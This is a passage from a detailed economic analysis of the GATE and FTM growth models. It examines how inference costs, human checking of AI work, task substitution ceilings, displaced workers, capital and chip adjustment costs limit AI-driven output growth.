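Davidson suggests that the surplus could also let AI think for longer. He cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In one of his examples, developers stop at a training run of 10^34, a hundredth of what full automation should take. They have enough chips to run 100 billion copies of the AI that the full training run would have produced. By using those chips to let the smaller AI think for longer, they might get as much output as 1 billion copies of the larger one. He thinks this could cut the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and in the FTM it brings full automation forward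 by about five years.

His example uses 100 times as much compute to run the model in exchange for using a hundredth as much to train it. At GATE's default exchange rate, the same saving in training would require 10,000 times as much compute to run the model. That would leave the equivalent of 10 million full-sized copies, still far more than the human research staff. The evidence from mathematics is the weaker part of the argument, because picking the best of 100 answers is often easy when someone can check them, and a firm that asks for 100 marketing plans has no such test.

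### Work that no chip does

Inference would be a tiny part of the fittings firm's cost of automating its invoices. On the figures above, processing its 60,000 invoices a year takes 2.4 × 10^19 operations. At the chip rental price in the *Takeoff speeds report*, $1 an hour for 10^14 operations a second, that would cost $67 a year.

The actual bill would be higher, because GATE and this calculation both assume that chips run at full speed. Well-tuned workloads typically reach 35% to 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, and badly tuned ones 10% to 20%. Some machines also stand idle for part of the month if most invoices arrive in the last few days. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the world's starting stock of compute by about a factor of ten to allow for unavailable capacity, but it made no such allowance in the price of new chips. Slow and idle chips might raise the fittings firm's bill from $67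 to several hundred dollars.

Connecting the AI to the accounting software costs far more. If a contractor charges $20,000 for the job, that equals about 300 years of inference at $67 a year. The next firm has different software and has to pay again. The developer pays for training once for everybody, and inference gets cheaper as chips improve, but integration has neither advantage. GATE has no term for integration costs. The FTM's definition of what AI can "readily" do excludes tasks for which integration would be unprofitable, but integration costs do not reduce the number of copies at work.

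The time people need to check AI output sets a tighter limit. If a clerk takes six minutes to match an invoice but only two to check an AI's match, the clerk can handle three times as many invoices as before, and adding chips won't increase that number. GATE would count a thousand digital clerks as a thousand clerks, whether or not anyone had time to check their work.

Users of GATE could try to represent such problems by raising $R_i$, the compute each digital worker needs. This works for slow chips, since halving a chip's speed has the same effect as doubling the compute each worker needs. It doesn't work for checking, because even a hundredfold increase in $R_i$ would leave more than 80 digital workers for every human on the tasks automated at the start, while the two-minute check limits the clerk to a threefold gain.

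A second AI could do the checking, if the two made different mistakes and the auditor accepted the arrangement. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may all approve the same forged invoice. Some of the clerks' work is also supervising the process itself. Somebody has to decide which invoices the AI may pay without asking, handle supplier complaints, and notice when a change to the order form has broken the process.

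Errors that get through also cause losses, which neither model deducts. In GATE, an AI that pays one invoice in twenty to the wrong account produces as much as one that never does, provided that both count as able to do the task. The firm's remaining staff would have to spend time correcting the 250 wrong payments each month.

### Paid projects as a test

Freelance work offers a rough test of whether one digital worker can do the work of one person. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how well AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, do real paid freelance projects. The score is the proportion of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as a human professional's.

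The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, so clients would still have needed a person for nearly every project. Even a much higher score would not show whether one copy can replace one worker, because that depends on which projects the AI fails.

An agent's overall score doesn't show whether it reliably completes certain kinds of project and reliably fails the rest, or whether success is closer to random within each kind. In the first case, clients can send it only the kinds it completes, and each copy working on them replaces a freelancer. GATE's sharp division between tasks AI can and can't do would then be about right. In the second case, clients have to inspect all its work, and the one-for-one rule doesn't hold.

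Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to succeed on every project, that inspecting its work takes a tenth of the time a freelancer would need to do the project, and that a freelancer redoes each failure from scratch. At a success rate of 2.5%, the client would need 107.5% as much human time as before and would be better off without AI. If a later agent succeeded 40% of the time, the client would still need 70% as much human time, a useful saving but far from replacing people. A rising success rate can therefore turn AI from a burden into a help quite suddenly, well before one copy can replace one worker.

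Freelance projects are an easy case in one respect. The client has already prepared a brief and the necessary files for a stranger, so the agent doesn't need inside knowledge of the client's workplace. But projects are harder than the tasks in GATE and the FTM, because each one combines many tasks and one bad step can spoil the result. An agent that fails a whole project may still have done most of its parts well, and if a freelancer could repair the work in only an hour, the 70% figure is too high.

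Inference also gets cheaper over time in both growth models. *GATE* starts with software efficiency growing at 70% a year and hardware efficiency at 27.5%. Together these make a digital worker about 2.7 times cheaper each year on tasks well within AI's capabilities. Davidson chose a deliberately cautious starting rate for software efficiency, a doubling every 2.5 years.

A lower price changes little for the easiest tasks, because GATE has thousands of surplus digital workers for them from the first year, but it could matter a great deal for the hardest. If costs kept falling at GATE's starting rate for three years, the hardware for a digital worker on the hardest tasks would drop from $1 million to just over $50,000. Cheaper inference doesn't reduce the hours people spend inspecting and repairing the AI's work, however. At a 40% success rate, a client who checks every freelance project and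 has the failures redone would still need 70% as much human time as without AI, even if the AI were free.

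## How unautomated tasks and displaced workers limit output

Suppose AI becomes free to run and stops making mistakes, but still can't do half the tasks in the economy. The fittings firm could match a million invoices a month, but it would still need people to repair the presses, deliver the fittings and persuade builders to buy them. How much total output rises depends on how well extra invoice matching can make up for a shortage of repairs and deliveries, and on whether the former clerks can do any of the work that is still scarce.

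### Combining plentiful and scarce tasks

The FTM and GATE both use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, a standard formula for combining inputs that can partly replace one another. In *GATE* it is

$$T = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\, di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho < 0$$

where $T_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that people and digital workers perform, and $T$ is the economy's total labour input, which then combines with capital to produce goods and services. The number $\rho$ is the substitution parameter. GATE's default is −0.65.

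A number raised to a negative power gets smaller as the number grows. If today's amount of a task counts as 1, the task contributes 1 to the integral. Ten times as much contributes 0.22, a hundred times as much contributes 0.05, and a thousand times as much contributes 0.01. The contribution can't go below zero, so increasing the task beyond a hundredfold gains almost nothing more. The tasks that people still do in the old amounts make up nearly all of the integral.

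Suppose AI expands half of all tasks and the other half stays the same. A tenfold expansion raises total labour input 2.1-fold, a hundredfold expansion 2.7-fold, and an unlimited expansion only 2.9-fold.

The ceiling exists only because $\rho$ is below zero. At $\rho = 0$, the formula becomes a geometric average. A hundredfold expansion of half the tasks then raises the total tenfold, and further expansion keeps raising it without limit. At $\rho = 0.5$, the same hundredfold expansion raises the total 30-fold. As $\rho$ falls far below zero, the total approaches the amount of the scarcest task, however much there is of the others.

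Economists often express the same assumption as an elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-\rho)$, which is 0.61 for GATE's default. If one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, buyers use only about 6% more of it, so they spend less on it. In the example above, the share of task spending that goes to the automated half of tasks falls from 50% to 18% after the tenfold expansion and to 5% after the hundredfold one. This is a form of the Baumol effect, in which spending shifts towards whatever has not become cheap. Davidson notes that the shrinking share doesn't cancel the gain in total output.

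### The ceiling when AI is unlimited

The ceiling takes only a few lines to derive. Let $x$ be the share of tasks that AI does in unlimited amounts. Those tasks contribute nothing to the integral, which leaves

$$T = (1-x)^{1/\rho} \times L_r$$

where $L_r$ is the number of people working on each remaining task.

If displaced workers can't move, $L_r$ stays at its old level, and labour input rises by a factor of $(1-x)^{1/\rho}$. If they spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets $1/(1-x)$ times as many people as before. Labour input then rises by a factor of

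$$\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)^{1-1/\rho}$$

With half of all tasks automated and $\rho$ at −0.65, output rises about 5.8-fold if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and 2.9-fold if they don't. The first figure is exactly twice the second because moving those workers doubles the workforce on the remaining tasks.

Output rises by less than labour input does, because the economy still has the same buildings and machines. GATE raises labour input to the power 0.65 to calculate its effect on output, which turns 5.8 into about 3.1 and 2.9 into 2. The same calculation for other shares gives these ceilings, compared with an economy that has no AI:

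| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers move | Output if workers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4-fold | 1.25-fold |
| 50% | 3.1-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| 95% | 140-fold | 20-fold |
| 99% | 2,000-fold | 100-fold |

Raising automation from 95% to 99% of tasks adds far more output than automating the first 95% did, because people then crowd into the last 1% of tasks and everything else is unlimited. No economy would reach the output levels in the bottom rows with today's stock of buildings and machines, but those rows show why growth in GATE is fastest near the end of automation.

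GATE's simulations start partway up the table because AI already does a tenth of tasks in practically unlimited amounts. From that starting point, automating half of all tasks raises output at most 2.6-fold if displaced workers can move freely to other tasks, and at most 1.8-fold if they can't.

The paper's worked example sets $\rho$ to −0.5, makes labour on a third of tasks unlimited, and assumes that workers do not move to other tasks. The paper reports that total output rises 2.25-fold. Under GATE's equations, however, 2.25 is the rise in labour input, and output would rise only about 1.7-fold unless capital also grew.

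### GATE's two settings for displaced workers

GATE has two settings for what happens to workers when AI takes over their tasks. In the default setting, the social planner can move any worker to any remaining task instantly and at no cost. For example, a clerk who matched invoices last month can repair presses this month as well as anyone else. The alternative setting allows no movement, because each worker has skills for only one task.

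The second setting is harsher than it first appears, because GATE makes the workforce on every task grow at the same rate as the population, including tasks that AI has taken over. The same share of young people therefore keeps training as invoice clerks, even decades after AI has automated that work. Real workforces change even when nobody switches occupation, because newcomers can enter different occupations from the retirees they replace. If careers last 40 years, newcomers replace a quarter of workers within ten years. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks and every newcomer trains for one of the others. Even if no existing worker retrained, the output ceiling would rise from 2-fold to about 2.3-fold after ten years.

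Output is easy to calculate for cases in between. If half of the displaced workers moved in the 50% example, output would rise about 2.6-fold. The result is the same if they all moved but were half as productive in their new work as the people already there. *GATE* omits such cases because they complicate the planner's choices. With free movement, the best policy is always to spread people evenly over the remaining tasks, and with no movement there is nothing to decide. When moving is costly, the planner must consider whether AI will soon take over the clerk's next task too. That depends on investment in chips and research, and the value of that investment depends on where people are working, so the program would have to solve both problems together. It would also have to track the number of people on each task, where it now needs only the total.

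Epoch AI does not describe either setting as realistic, but offers the two as a way to judge how much labour frictions matter. The *GATE* paper cites research on how workers respond to large shocks, such as new trade competition, which typically finds substantial obstacles to moving between industries, occupations and regions. On this evidence, the default overstates how easily displaced workers can move, at least in the first years after a task is automated.

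The FTM has no equivalent of the second setting. In the FTM, workers move to tasks that AI can't yet do as soon as the move is profitable, with no delay for retraining or looking for work. Davidson notes that the model omits such delays, though he thinks they matter little for AI research.

### How much the choice of setting matters

Epoch AI's publications give different impressions of how much reallocation matters. The *GATE* paper says that leaving out the middle cases has "material implications" for the model's predictions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) wrote that labour frictions and other obstacles slowed growth in their simulations less than they had expected. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. When they ruled out reallocation, made investors uncertain about how far automation would go, and reduced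 the return on research, growth was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

The formula helps to explain this result. If the stock of capital is constant and AI is unlimited on the tasks it can do, automation raises output each year by roughly

$$1.65 \times \frac{\text{share of tasks newly automated}}{\text{share still left to people}}$$

when workers move freely. When they can't move, the 1.65 becomes 1. Suppose AI has automated 40% of tasks and adds another five percentage points a year, which in GATE requires effective training compute to slightly more than double annually. Growth from automation is then about 14% a year with free movement and 8% without it.

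Both rates are far above the 3% at which the world economy grows, so reallocation is secondary to the question of whether GATE predicts a great acceleration. But a cut of about two-fifths in the growth rate makes a large difference to a forecast of output in a particular year. That cut is also close to the drop that Potlogea and Ho found from all three obstacles together. They don't report the effect of reallocation alone, so its share of that drop is unknown.

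The effect can look small for two other reasons. An economy growing at 20% a year takes only about two and a half years to make up the difference between 2-fold and 3.1-fold output. And in GATE the difference eventually disappears, because once AI can do everything, digital workers staff every task and it hardly matters where people work. Reallocation has its largest effect in the years when AI can do most tasks but not all of them, which is also when the most people would be looking for a new occupation.

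A chart of growth against the share of tasks automated also omits how long it takes to reach each share. If obstacles to investment delay 40% automation by five years, the chart shows the growth rate at that point but not the delay.

### A case between the two extremes

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the job search that GATE leaves out. It divides workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others, such as construction. AI directly affects only the cognitive group. Displaced cognitive workers search for new jobs, but less effectively outside their own group. If employers are slow to cut wages, lower demand for cognitive work reduces the number of jobs instead.

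In the most extreme of the paper's three scenarios for the United States, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output that year is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in other occupations. The wage gap reflects strong demand for workers to move into those other occupations, but moving is hard, so many remain unemployed.

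A 32% gain is small compared with the ceilings in the table, mostly for reasons unrelated to job search. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI raises productivity on each task by only a limited amount, that people keep doing manual occupations, and that the supply of capital grows slowly. Their model is optimistic about displaced workers in one respect, because anyone who finds a job in the other group immediately earns that group's full wage, with no pay cut for lost skills or seniority.

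Over a longer period, retraining may solve much of the problem. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues simulate 20 years of improving AI in a model that lets workers retrain. They cut the cost of adopting AI by 90%, multiply the amount of work exposed to it by nine, and slow the rate at which firms' data goes out of date by 90%. Even so, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5%. This result depends on their estimate that labour and AI strongly complement each other, so it wouldn't carry over to GATE, where a digital worker replaces a person one for one on any task AI can do.

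### Weak links and the value of rho

The ceilings depend heavily on $\rho$, and the evidence for GATE's value is indirect. Epoch AI took a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from a review of studies of the American economy, converted both ends into substitution parameters, and chose a value near the middle. Those studies measured how easily capital replaces labour, but GATE uses the figure for how easily one task replaces another. A firm may easily replace a worker with a machine and still be unable to make up for broken presses by matching more invoices.

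GATE lets users set $\rho$ anywhere from −5 to −0.2. With half of all tasks automated and unlimited AI on them, the output ceiling varies as follows:

| Substitution parameter | Elasticity | Output if workers move | Output if workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 15-fold | 9.5-fold |
| −0.65 (default) | 0.61 | 3.1-fold | 2-fold |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.7-fold | 1.1-fold |

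At −5, almost the whole gain comes from displaced workers moving to other tasks. An economy that automates half its tasks grows by 72% in total if those workers move, but by only 9% if they can't. The harder it is to replace one task with another, the more it matters whether people can move to the scarce tasks. Someone who expects strong bottlenecks therefore has more reason than Epoch AI does to care about labour frictions.

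The economist Charles Jones calls the scarce tasks "weak links", after the chain that breaks at its weakest point. In his 2026 paper with Korinek, the elasticity is 0.5, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of −1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value at which the ceiling disappears. According to the paper, separate work by Jones and Christopher Tonetti assumes an elasticity below 0.5.

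Because of weak links, an AI that excels at only one task adds little to output. Suppose invoice matching is a thousandth of all labour and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Unlimited free invoice matching would then raise the economy's labour input by 0.1% if the clerks do not move to other work, and by 0.2% if they all do. Further improvement in the AI's invoice matching would add nothing.

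Unautomated tasks also limit research. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas, but laboratories still depend on physical work, so faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all three scenarios. They call this a probable lower bound because their model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. In the FTM, hardware and software research each have a CES function like the one for goods and services, so research tasks that AI can't do limit AI progress as well as output.

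The 2026 paper also applies the formula at a finer scale than GATE. In GATE, if AI can review contracts, a review by a digital worker adds as much to output as one by a lawyer. Korinek and colleagues treat each contract review as a separate item, and an AI review is an imperfect substitute for a human one, with the same elasticity of 0.5. However many reviews AI completes, the contracts that people still review by hand limit output. This assumption makes more sense when the contracts belong to different firms, because a fast review at one company doesn't help another whose contract is still waiting for a lawyer. It would be odd if a client could send any contract to either reviewer.

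The *GATE* paper acknowledges that a single constant is a crude summary of all this. How AI and people complement each other probably differs from task to task and will change over time. Within one job, tasks that nobody thinks of as skilled can limit output. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to wait for reviews and attend meetings. If coding fills half of the developer's week, doubling its speed saves at most a quarter of the week, and reviewers may become slower as more code reaches them.

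### Buildings, machines and land

Even if AI could do every cognitive task, output would depend on physical things. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of building a house, which takes materials and equipment that no amount of thinking can replace. In the FTM, if capital and technology stay fixed, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion copies of a human-level AI to a trillion might increase output by much less than a factor of two.

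The same formula gives the cap, with capital as the scarce input. If capital has weight $s$ in the CES function, unlimited labour multiplies output by $s^{1/\rho}$. For illustration, if $\rho$ is −0.5, the cap is four when capital's weight is 0.5 and about six when it is 0.4, so a modest reduction in the weight can raise the cap by about half.

GATE has no such cap. It combines labour and capital with a Cobb-Douglas function, the special case in which $\rho$ is zero:

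$$Y = A\,T^{0.65} K^{0.35}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is the stock of buildings and machines other than AI hardware, and $A$ is a constant for the general level of technology. Even if $K$ stays fixed, ten times as much labour gives about 4.5 times as much output, and a hundred times as much gives 20 times. Output in GATE reaches the FTM's fourfold limit when labour input rises only 8.4-fold.

The two models differ most at full automation. Labour could then increase 18,000-fold, which under GATE's equation would raise output roughly 500-fold with the world's existing buildings and machines. The FTM's fourfold limit covers only cognitive labour, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but GATE's is hard to believe for any economy that makes physical things.

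For example, if the fittings firm's presses run for eight hours a day, extra labour could keep them running around the clock and triple production. Better maintenance and less scrap might add a little more. After that, the firm needs more presses to increase output, whether it has ten times or ten thousand times as many workers. GATE's formula is more plausible over a decade, when firms have time to redesign products and factories to use less machinery. It is least plausible over a year or two, but some of GATE's fastest growth happens within a few years.

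GATE also counts repairing a press as labour that a digital worker can do, although in practice that would take a robot. Robots are capital, so the supply of machines would limit part of the labour that GATE treats as plentiful.

In the longer run, the economy can build more capital, and how long the limit lasts depends on how much it costs to build capital quickly. If capital grows in step with output, tenfold labour eventually gives tenfold output in GATE. But nobody can make more land or natural resources. GATE users can include these as a fixed factor with an exponent between 0 and 0.3, though the default of 0 gives it no effect. At 0.3, multiplying labour by ten raises output 2.2-fold, and multiplying both labour and capital by ten raises it fivefold.

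Slow growth in capital also affects how income is divided. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, machines are scarce relative to the AI that uses them, so the machines' owners earn more. Labour's share of American income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030.

### Tasks that AI may never do

By default, GATE and the FTM both assume that enough effective compute eventually automates every task they cover. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) treat this as an open question. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines automate the simpler ones first. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit, machines reach it, and wages collapse once people are no longer needed. Wages may instead rise forever if complexity has no limit and enough of the economy's work consists of highly complex tasks, because people then always have something left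 to do. Wages can also fall well before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than the economy accumulates capital for people to work with.

Some tasks could stay with people for reasons other than complexity. The *GATE* paper mentions laws that might prevent AI from replacing judges or lawyers. People may also want a human performer or priest, however good the AI alternative is.

GATE's users can explore this case by setting a maximum share of tasks that AI will ever do. Epoch AI reports that if the maximum is high enough, the model behaves similarly until automation reaches it. If automation stops at 80%, unlimited AI with today's capital raises output to 14 times the level of an economy without AI. New capital could raise output further, but labour input then grows only as fast as the human population, because GATE has no other source of technological progress. The boom therefore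 ends if 20% of tasks are never automated.

If 1% of tasks remain unautomated, the ceiling on output is so high that the economy would probably run short of land or energy before reaching it. A forecast of explosive growth requires the unautomated share to be very small or to keep shrinking, but AI doesn't have to do every task.

### Limits on output and delays in using AI

All these ceilings limit how much output AI adds once organisations use it, not how soon they start. A shortage of press repairers limits the fittings firm on the first day after it automates its invoices, and still limits it ten years later if nothing else changes. If the firm waits two years for the accounting software, it loses two years of savings, but the wait has no effect after that.

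A modeller can't use one of these problems to represent the other, even though both can appear in a year's statistics as capable AI and disappointing output. Lowering GATE's $\rho$ to −5 to represent slow adoption would reduce output in the early years, but it would also permanently cut the ceiling at 50% automation from 3.1-fold to 1.7-fold, even after every firm had finished installing AI.

Software security shows how unautomated tasks can limit output. Suppose a software company uses AI to find security flaws ten times as fast as people did, but the same few engineers still check the reports and write and test the repairs.

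Doubling the number of reports again would do little for security, and could make it worse if the engineers had to spend more of their time sorting through them. AI that wrote good fixes would relieve the shortage, until the time people need to test and install the new versions became the limit.

Displaced workers can add to the shortfall in output even after they find new jobs. Suppose a chatbot takes over most of a call centre's enquiries, and the people who used to answer them move to lower-paid office jobs.

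These workers would fit neither of GATE's settings. Some of their skills carry over to the new jobs, which the second setting rules out. The default setting, free reallocation, assumes that people spread out over everything AI can't do, where their work is worth more than before. These workers would instead move to lower-paid office jobs, which may resemble their old ones closely enough to be among the next that AI takes over. If the lower pay reflects lower productivity, moving them raises output less than the default implies.

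When adoption is incomplete, the ceiling formula should use the share of tasks for which firms have adopted AI. Suppose AI could do 60% of all tasks but firms use it for only 15%. With free movement and today's capital, a 60% share gives a ceiling of about 4.5 times the output of an economy without AI, and a 15% share gives 1.3 times. GATE would use 60% immediately. In a real economy, output could rise for years from the lower ceiling towards the higher one as more firms adopt AI, even if AI itself did not improve.

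## Adjustment costs on chips and capital

An adjustment cost is the extra cost of expanding a stock of equipment quickly. For example, a press maker with a full order book might charge the list price for delivery next year but twice that for delivery next month, because it would have to run night shifts and outbid other firms for steel. GATE assumes a steep adjustment cost for chips and a mild one for all other capital.

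### The cost of building quickly

For chips, the total bill in *GATE* is

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\, a_Q H}\left[\left(\frac{a_Q I_q H}{Q}+1\right)^{\chi}-1\right]$$

$Q$ is the existing stock of chips, in operations a year, and $H$ is the number of operations a year that a dollar of new hardware performs. $I_q$ is the cost of the year's new chips at list price, and $I_Q$ is their actual cost. By default, the timescale $a_Q$ is 2 years and the exponent $\chi$ is 4.

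The formula is easier to read if $x$ stands for the new chips as a share of the existing stock. The bill, as a multiple of the existing stock's list price, is then

$$\frac{(1+2x)^4-1}{8}$$

Adding as many chips in a year as already exist makes $x$ equal to 1. Three to the fourth power is 81, so the cost is 80/8, or 10 times the list price. Spreading the same expansion over three years of 26% growth costs about 2.1 times the list price, ignoring chips that wear out in the meantime.

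For other capital, the bill is

$$I_K = I_k + \frac{a_K I_k^2}{2K}$$

where $K$ is the existing stock and the timescale $a_K$ is 1 year. Doubling this stock in a year costs 1.5 times the list price. The two formulas have the same form when $\chi$ is 2, so chips differ only in their steeper exponent and longer timescale.

| Added in one year, as a share of the stock | Chips: multiple of list price | Other capital: multiple of list price |
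|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 2 |

Under the adjustment cost formula, spending the list price of the existing stock in one year adds 37% to the stock of chips, or 73% to the stock of other capital. The remaining 27% of the spending on other capital is lost to adjustment costs. The parameter table in *GATE* puts this loss at around 70%, probably because it lists the share that survives instead of the share that is lost.

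Epoch AI took the two-year timescale for chips from a study of 635 semiconductor factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. It had no comparable data for the exponent, so it chose 4 because chipmaking depends on specialised machines and chemicals that suppliers can't quickly make more of, which should make costs rise more steeply than for ordinary capital. Across the ranges users can choose from, doubling the chip stock in a year costs from 2.3 to 156 times the list price.

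The evidence for other capital is more direct. A study of the British economy between 1970 and 2000 estimated the timescale at about 1 to 3 years, and later estimates range from 0.1 to 10 years. GATE's default of 1 year is at the low end of the British range. At 3 years, doubling the capital stock would cost 2.5 times the list price, compared with 1.5 times at the default.

GATE converts the waiting time measured in the fab study into a higher price for chips. A company that orders a fab today gets no chips from it for about two years, whatever it pays, but GATE's planner can have the chips in the first year by paying ten times as much. The formula also compares new chips with the chips already running and has no term for the number of fabs, so the planner can double the stock one year and buy nothing the next without leaving any fab idle in the model.

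### What the formulas do to GATE's first year

At list price, GATE's starting stock of computing power for running AI would cost $10 billion. Without an adjustment cost, the nearly $20 trillion a year that the planner puts into AI would buy 2,000 times that stock if it all went on chips. With the adjustment cost, it buys about five times that stock.

The same arithmetic suggests that the default adjustment cost is too steep for the starting stock. Epoch AI estimates that the big AI firms spent around $200 billion on computing in 2024. Under the formula, that sum buys only 1.3 times the starting stock, at nearly 16 times the list price. An H100 chip that GATE prices at $30,000 would have cost about $470,000. Part of the mismatch arises because Epoch AI cut the starting stock tenfold to exclude capacity that AI developers can't use. Without that cut, the price would be about 4 times the list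 price, which is still high after allowing for buildings, cooling and networks.

For ordinary capital, adjustment costs hardly matter at first. In GATE, the world's buildings and machines are worth about $450 trillion, four times a year's output, so the world couldn't double them in a year even without adjustment costs. If the planner invested half of world output in them, or $55 trillion, adjustment costs would take about 5% of the money. The stock would grow by 11.6% before depreciation, but by only 5% after it. The shortage of machines and buildings therefore lasts because there is so much capital to build.

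### Chip failures and waste heat

Chips also wear out quickly. GATE removes 30% of the chip stock each year, compared with 6.5% of other capital, so about a third of the chips bought in a given year are still running three years later. The 30% rate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years.

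*GATE* attributes its high depreciation rate of 30% to obsolescence as well as failures. But the model measures the stock in operations, and a chip performs just as many operations after a better one comes out. Its owner might scrap it to free up electricity or space, but GATE doesn't model either constraint. If failures have become rarer since Titan, 30% is too high.

Depreciation raises the adjustment cost because the formula applies to replacements as well as additions. Keeping the number of chips constant means replacing 30% of the stock each year at 2.3 times the list price. A real chip industry that sold the same number of chips last year would already have the factories to make them again without charging a premium.

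GATE's last limit on chips is heat. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, and enough of them would warm the planet. The model calculates usable computing power as

$$\tilde Q = \frac{Q}{1+Q/C_L}$$

where $C_L$ is 2 × 10^38 operations a year. When the stock is 1% of the limit, the world loses 1% of its computing power, and when the stock equals the limit it loses half. The default limit allows computers to use 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates, which is about 100 times humanity's present energy consumption.

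The heat limit is too high to slow the transition. If software reached GATE's default ceiling, the training run for full automation would take about 3 × 10^32 physical operations, roughly 1/600,000 of what the limit allows in a year. Even the lowest setting, which restricts computers to today's energy consumption, would allow about 270 such runs a year. Power stations and grid connections could hold back data centres much sooner, but GATE represents them only through the general adjustment cost. *GATE* lists electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity among the constraints that a later version should model separately.

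### Chip supply in the FTM

The FTM has no adjustment cost. It directly sets how fast the supply of chips can grow, and paying more can't speed up that growth. After the investors' "wake-up", global spending on chips grows by about 22% a year.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson reached this figure by averaging three rough estimates. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had grown by 14% to 29% a year, so he used 15% to 30%. Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45%, but munitions are simpler to make than chips, so he used 20% to 30%. Estimates of fab construction time ranged from two to five years, which suggested 10% to 25%. The midpoints average about 22%. He would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%.

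Growth in the rest of the economy adds to this rate, so if AI raises world economic growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows four percentage points faster. Once spending on chips reaches 10% of world output, it no longer grows faster than output, though in most simulations AI can do every cognitive task before then.

The full report caps spending on hardware research at 3% of world output, while Davidson's summary caps it at 1%. The difference matters little for the first decade, because spending that starts at about $70 billion a year and grows by 17% a year would take some 15 years to reach the lower cap and 20 to reach the higher one.

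Spending on hardware research also takes a long time to produce better chips. In the FTM, each doubling of cumulative hardware research doubles operations per dollar about five times. When growth in annual spending rises from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to grow faster than 10% a year, because most of it consists of past research. Davidson thinks the modeled response may be too slow, since research budgets could more than double immediately once investors recognize AI's economic potential, but he doubts that the field could use so much money productively.

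A better design then has to go into production, which takes a year under the FTM's best-guess setting. Existing factories can make some new designs almost immediately, while others need a new fab. This delay, labelled "hardware adoption delay" in the public version of the model, runs from a chip's design to its commercial release and is unrelated to firms adopting AI. Manufacturers then need months or years to make enough of the new chips to raise the world's computing power noticeably.

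### Two GATE options that reduce investment

GATE's default planner knows exactly what research will achieve and counts all of its benefits, including those that would go to a company's competitors. Real companies invest less because rivals copy their discoveries. To represent this, users can switch on a research wedge, which makes the planner undervalue spending on better chips and software. Its default value is 8, and users can set it between 2 and 20.

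The model finds the planner's best plan under this mistaken belief, then runs the economy with the true returns to research. The planner never notices that research is going better than expected. *GATE* describes the size of the mistake differently in its main text and its appendix. In the main text, the planner counts only an eighth of the money spent. Because research in GATE has steeply diminishing returns, the planner would then expect it to advance at about 75% of its true speed. In the appendix, the planner underestimates the returns themselves eightfold, which is a far larger error.

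The uncertainty option makes the planner unsure how far automation will go. By default, the planner considers five curves that relate compute to the share of tasks AI can automate. All five are identical at first, but four level off before AI can do every task. A risk-averse planner invests less while these four remain possible, and discards each one when a larger training run shows that automation has passed that curve's plateau.

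Both options can delay full automation by slowing research or the purchase of chips. Neither affects how soon an organisation uses AI that it could already run. The planner also learns what AI can do from the size of the training run alone, whether or not anyone uses the AI.

### What happens when a new chip starts work

Once a chip is running, GATE has no further delay. The model's equation for the growth of effective compute is

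$$\dot C = C\,\frac{\dot S}{S} - 0.3\,C + I_q H S$$

where $C$ is the stock of effective compute, $S$ is software efficiency and the dot means growth per year. The last term is the new chips, which the planner can put to work as soon as they join the stock.

One more chip may add only a tiny amount of output, but the gain is immediate. When a larger training run makes a new task automatable, the gain is bigger and also immediate. If the automatable share of tasks rises from 40% to 41%, with plenty of chips and workers free to move, output rises by about 2.8% with no new buildings or machines. GATE's program runs in one-year steps, and the whole gain arrives in the same step as the rise in the automatable share. If organisations instead adopted AI for those tasks evenly over eight years, output would rise by about 0.35% a year.

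Adjustment costs would raise the price of the chips that match the fittings firm's invoices, and might even keep the firm from getting any. But when the data centre has spare chips, GATE leaves out the months of testing and auditing. GATE treats a press the same way. The firm pays more to get one quickly, and the press works at full capacity once the firm has paid.

The constraints in this section are adjustment costs, chip failures, the heat limit, the FTM's hardware delay and spending caps, and GATE's two options. They affect how many machines exist, how good they are or how much people invest in them, but none slows a firm's use of a machine that is already available.

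### Can adjustment costs imitate slow adoption?

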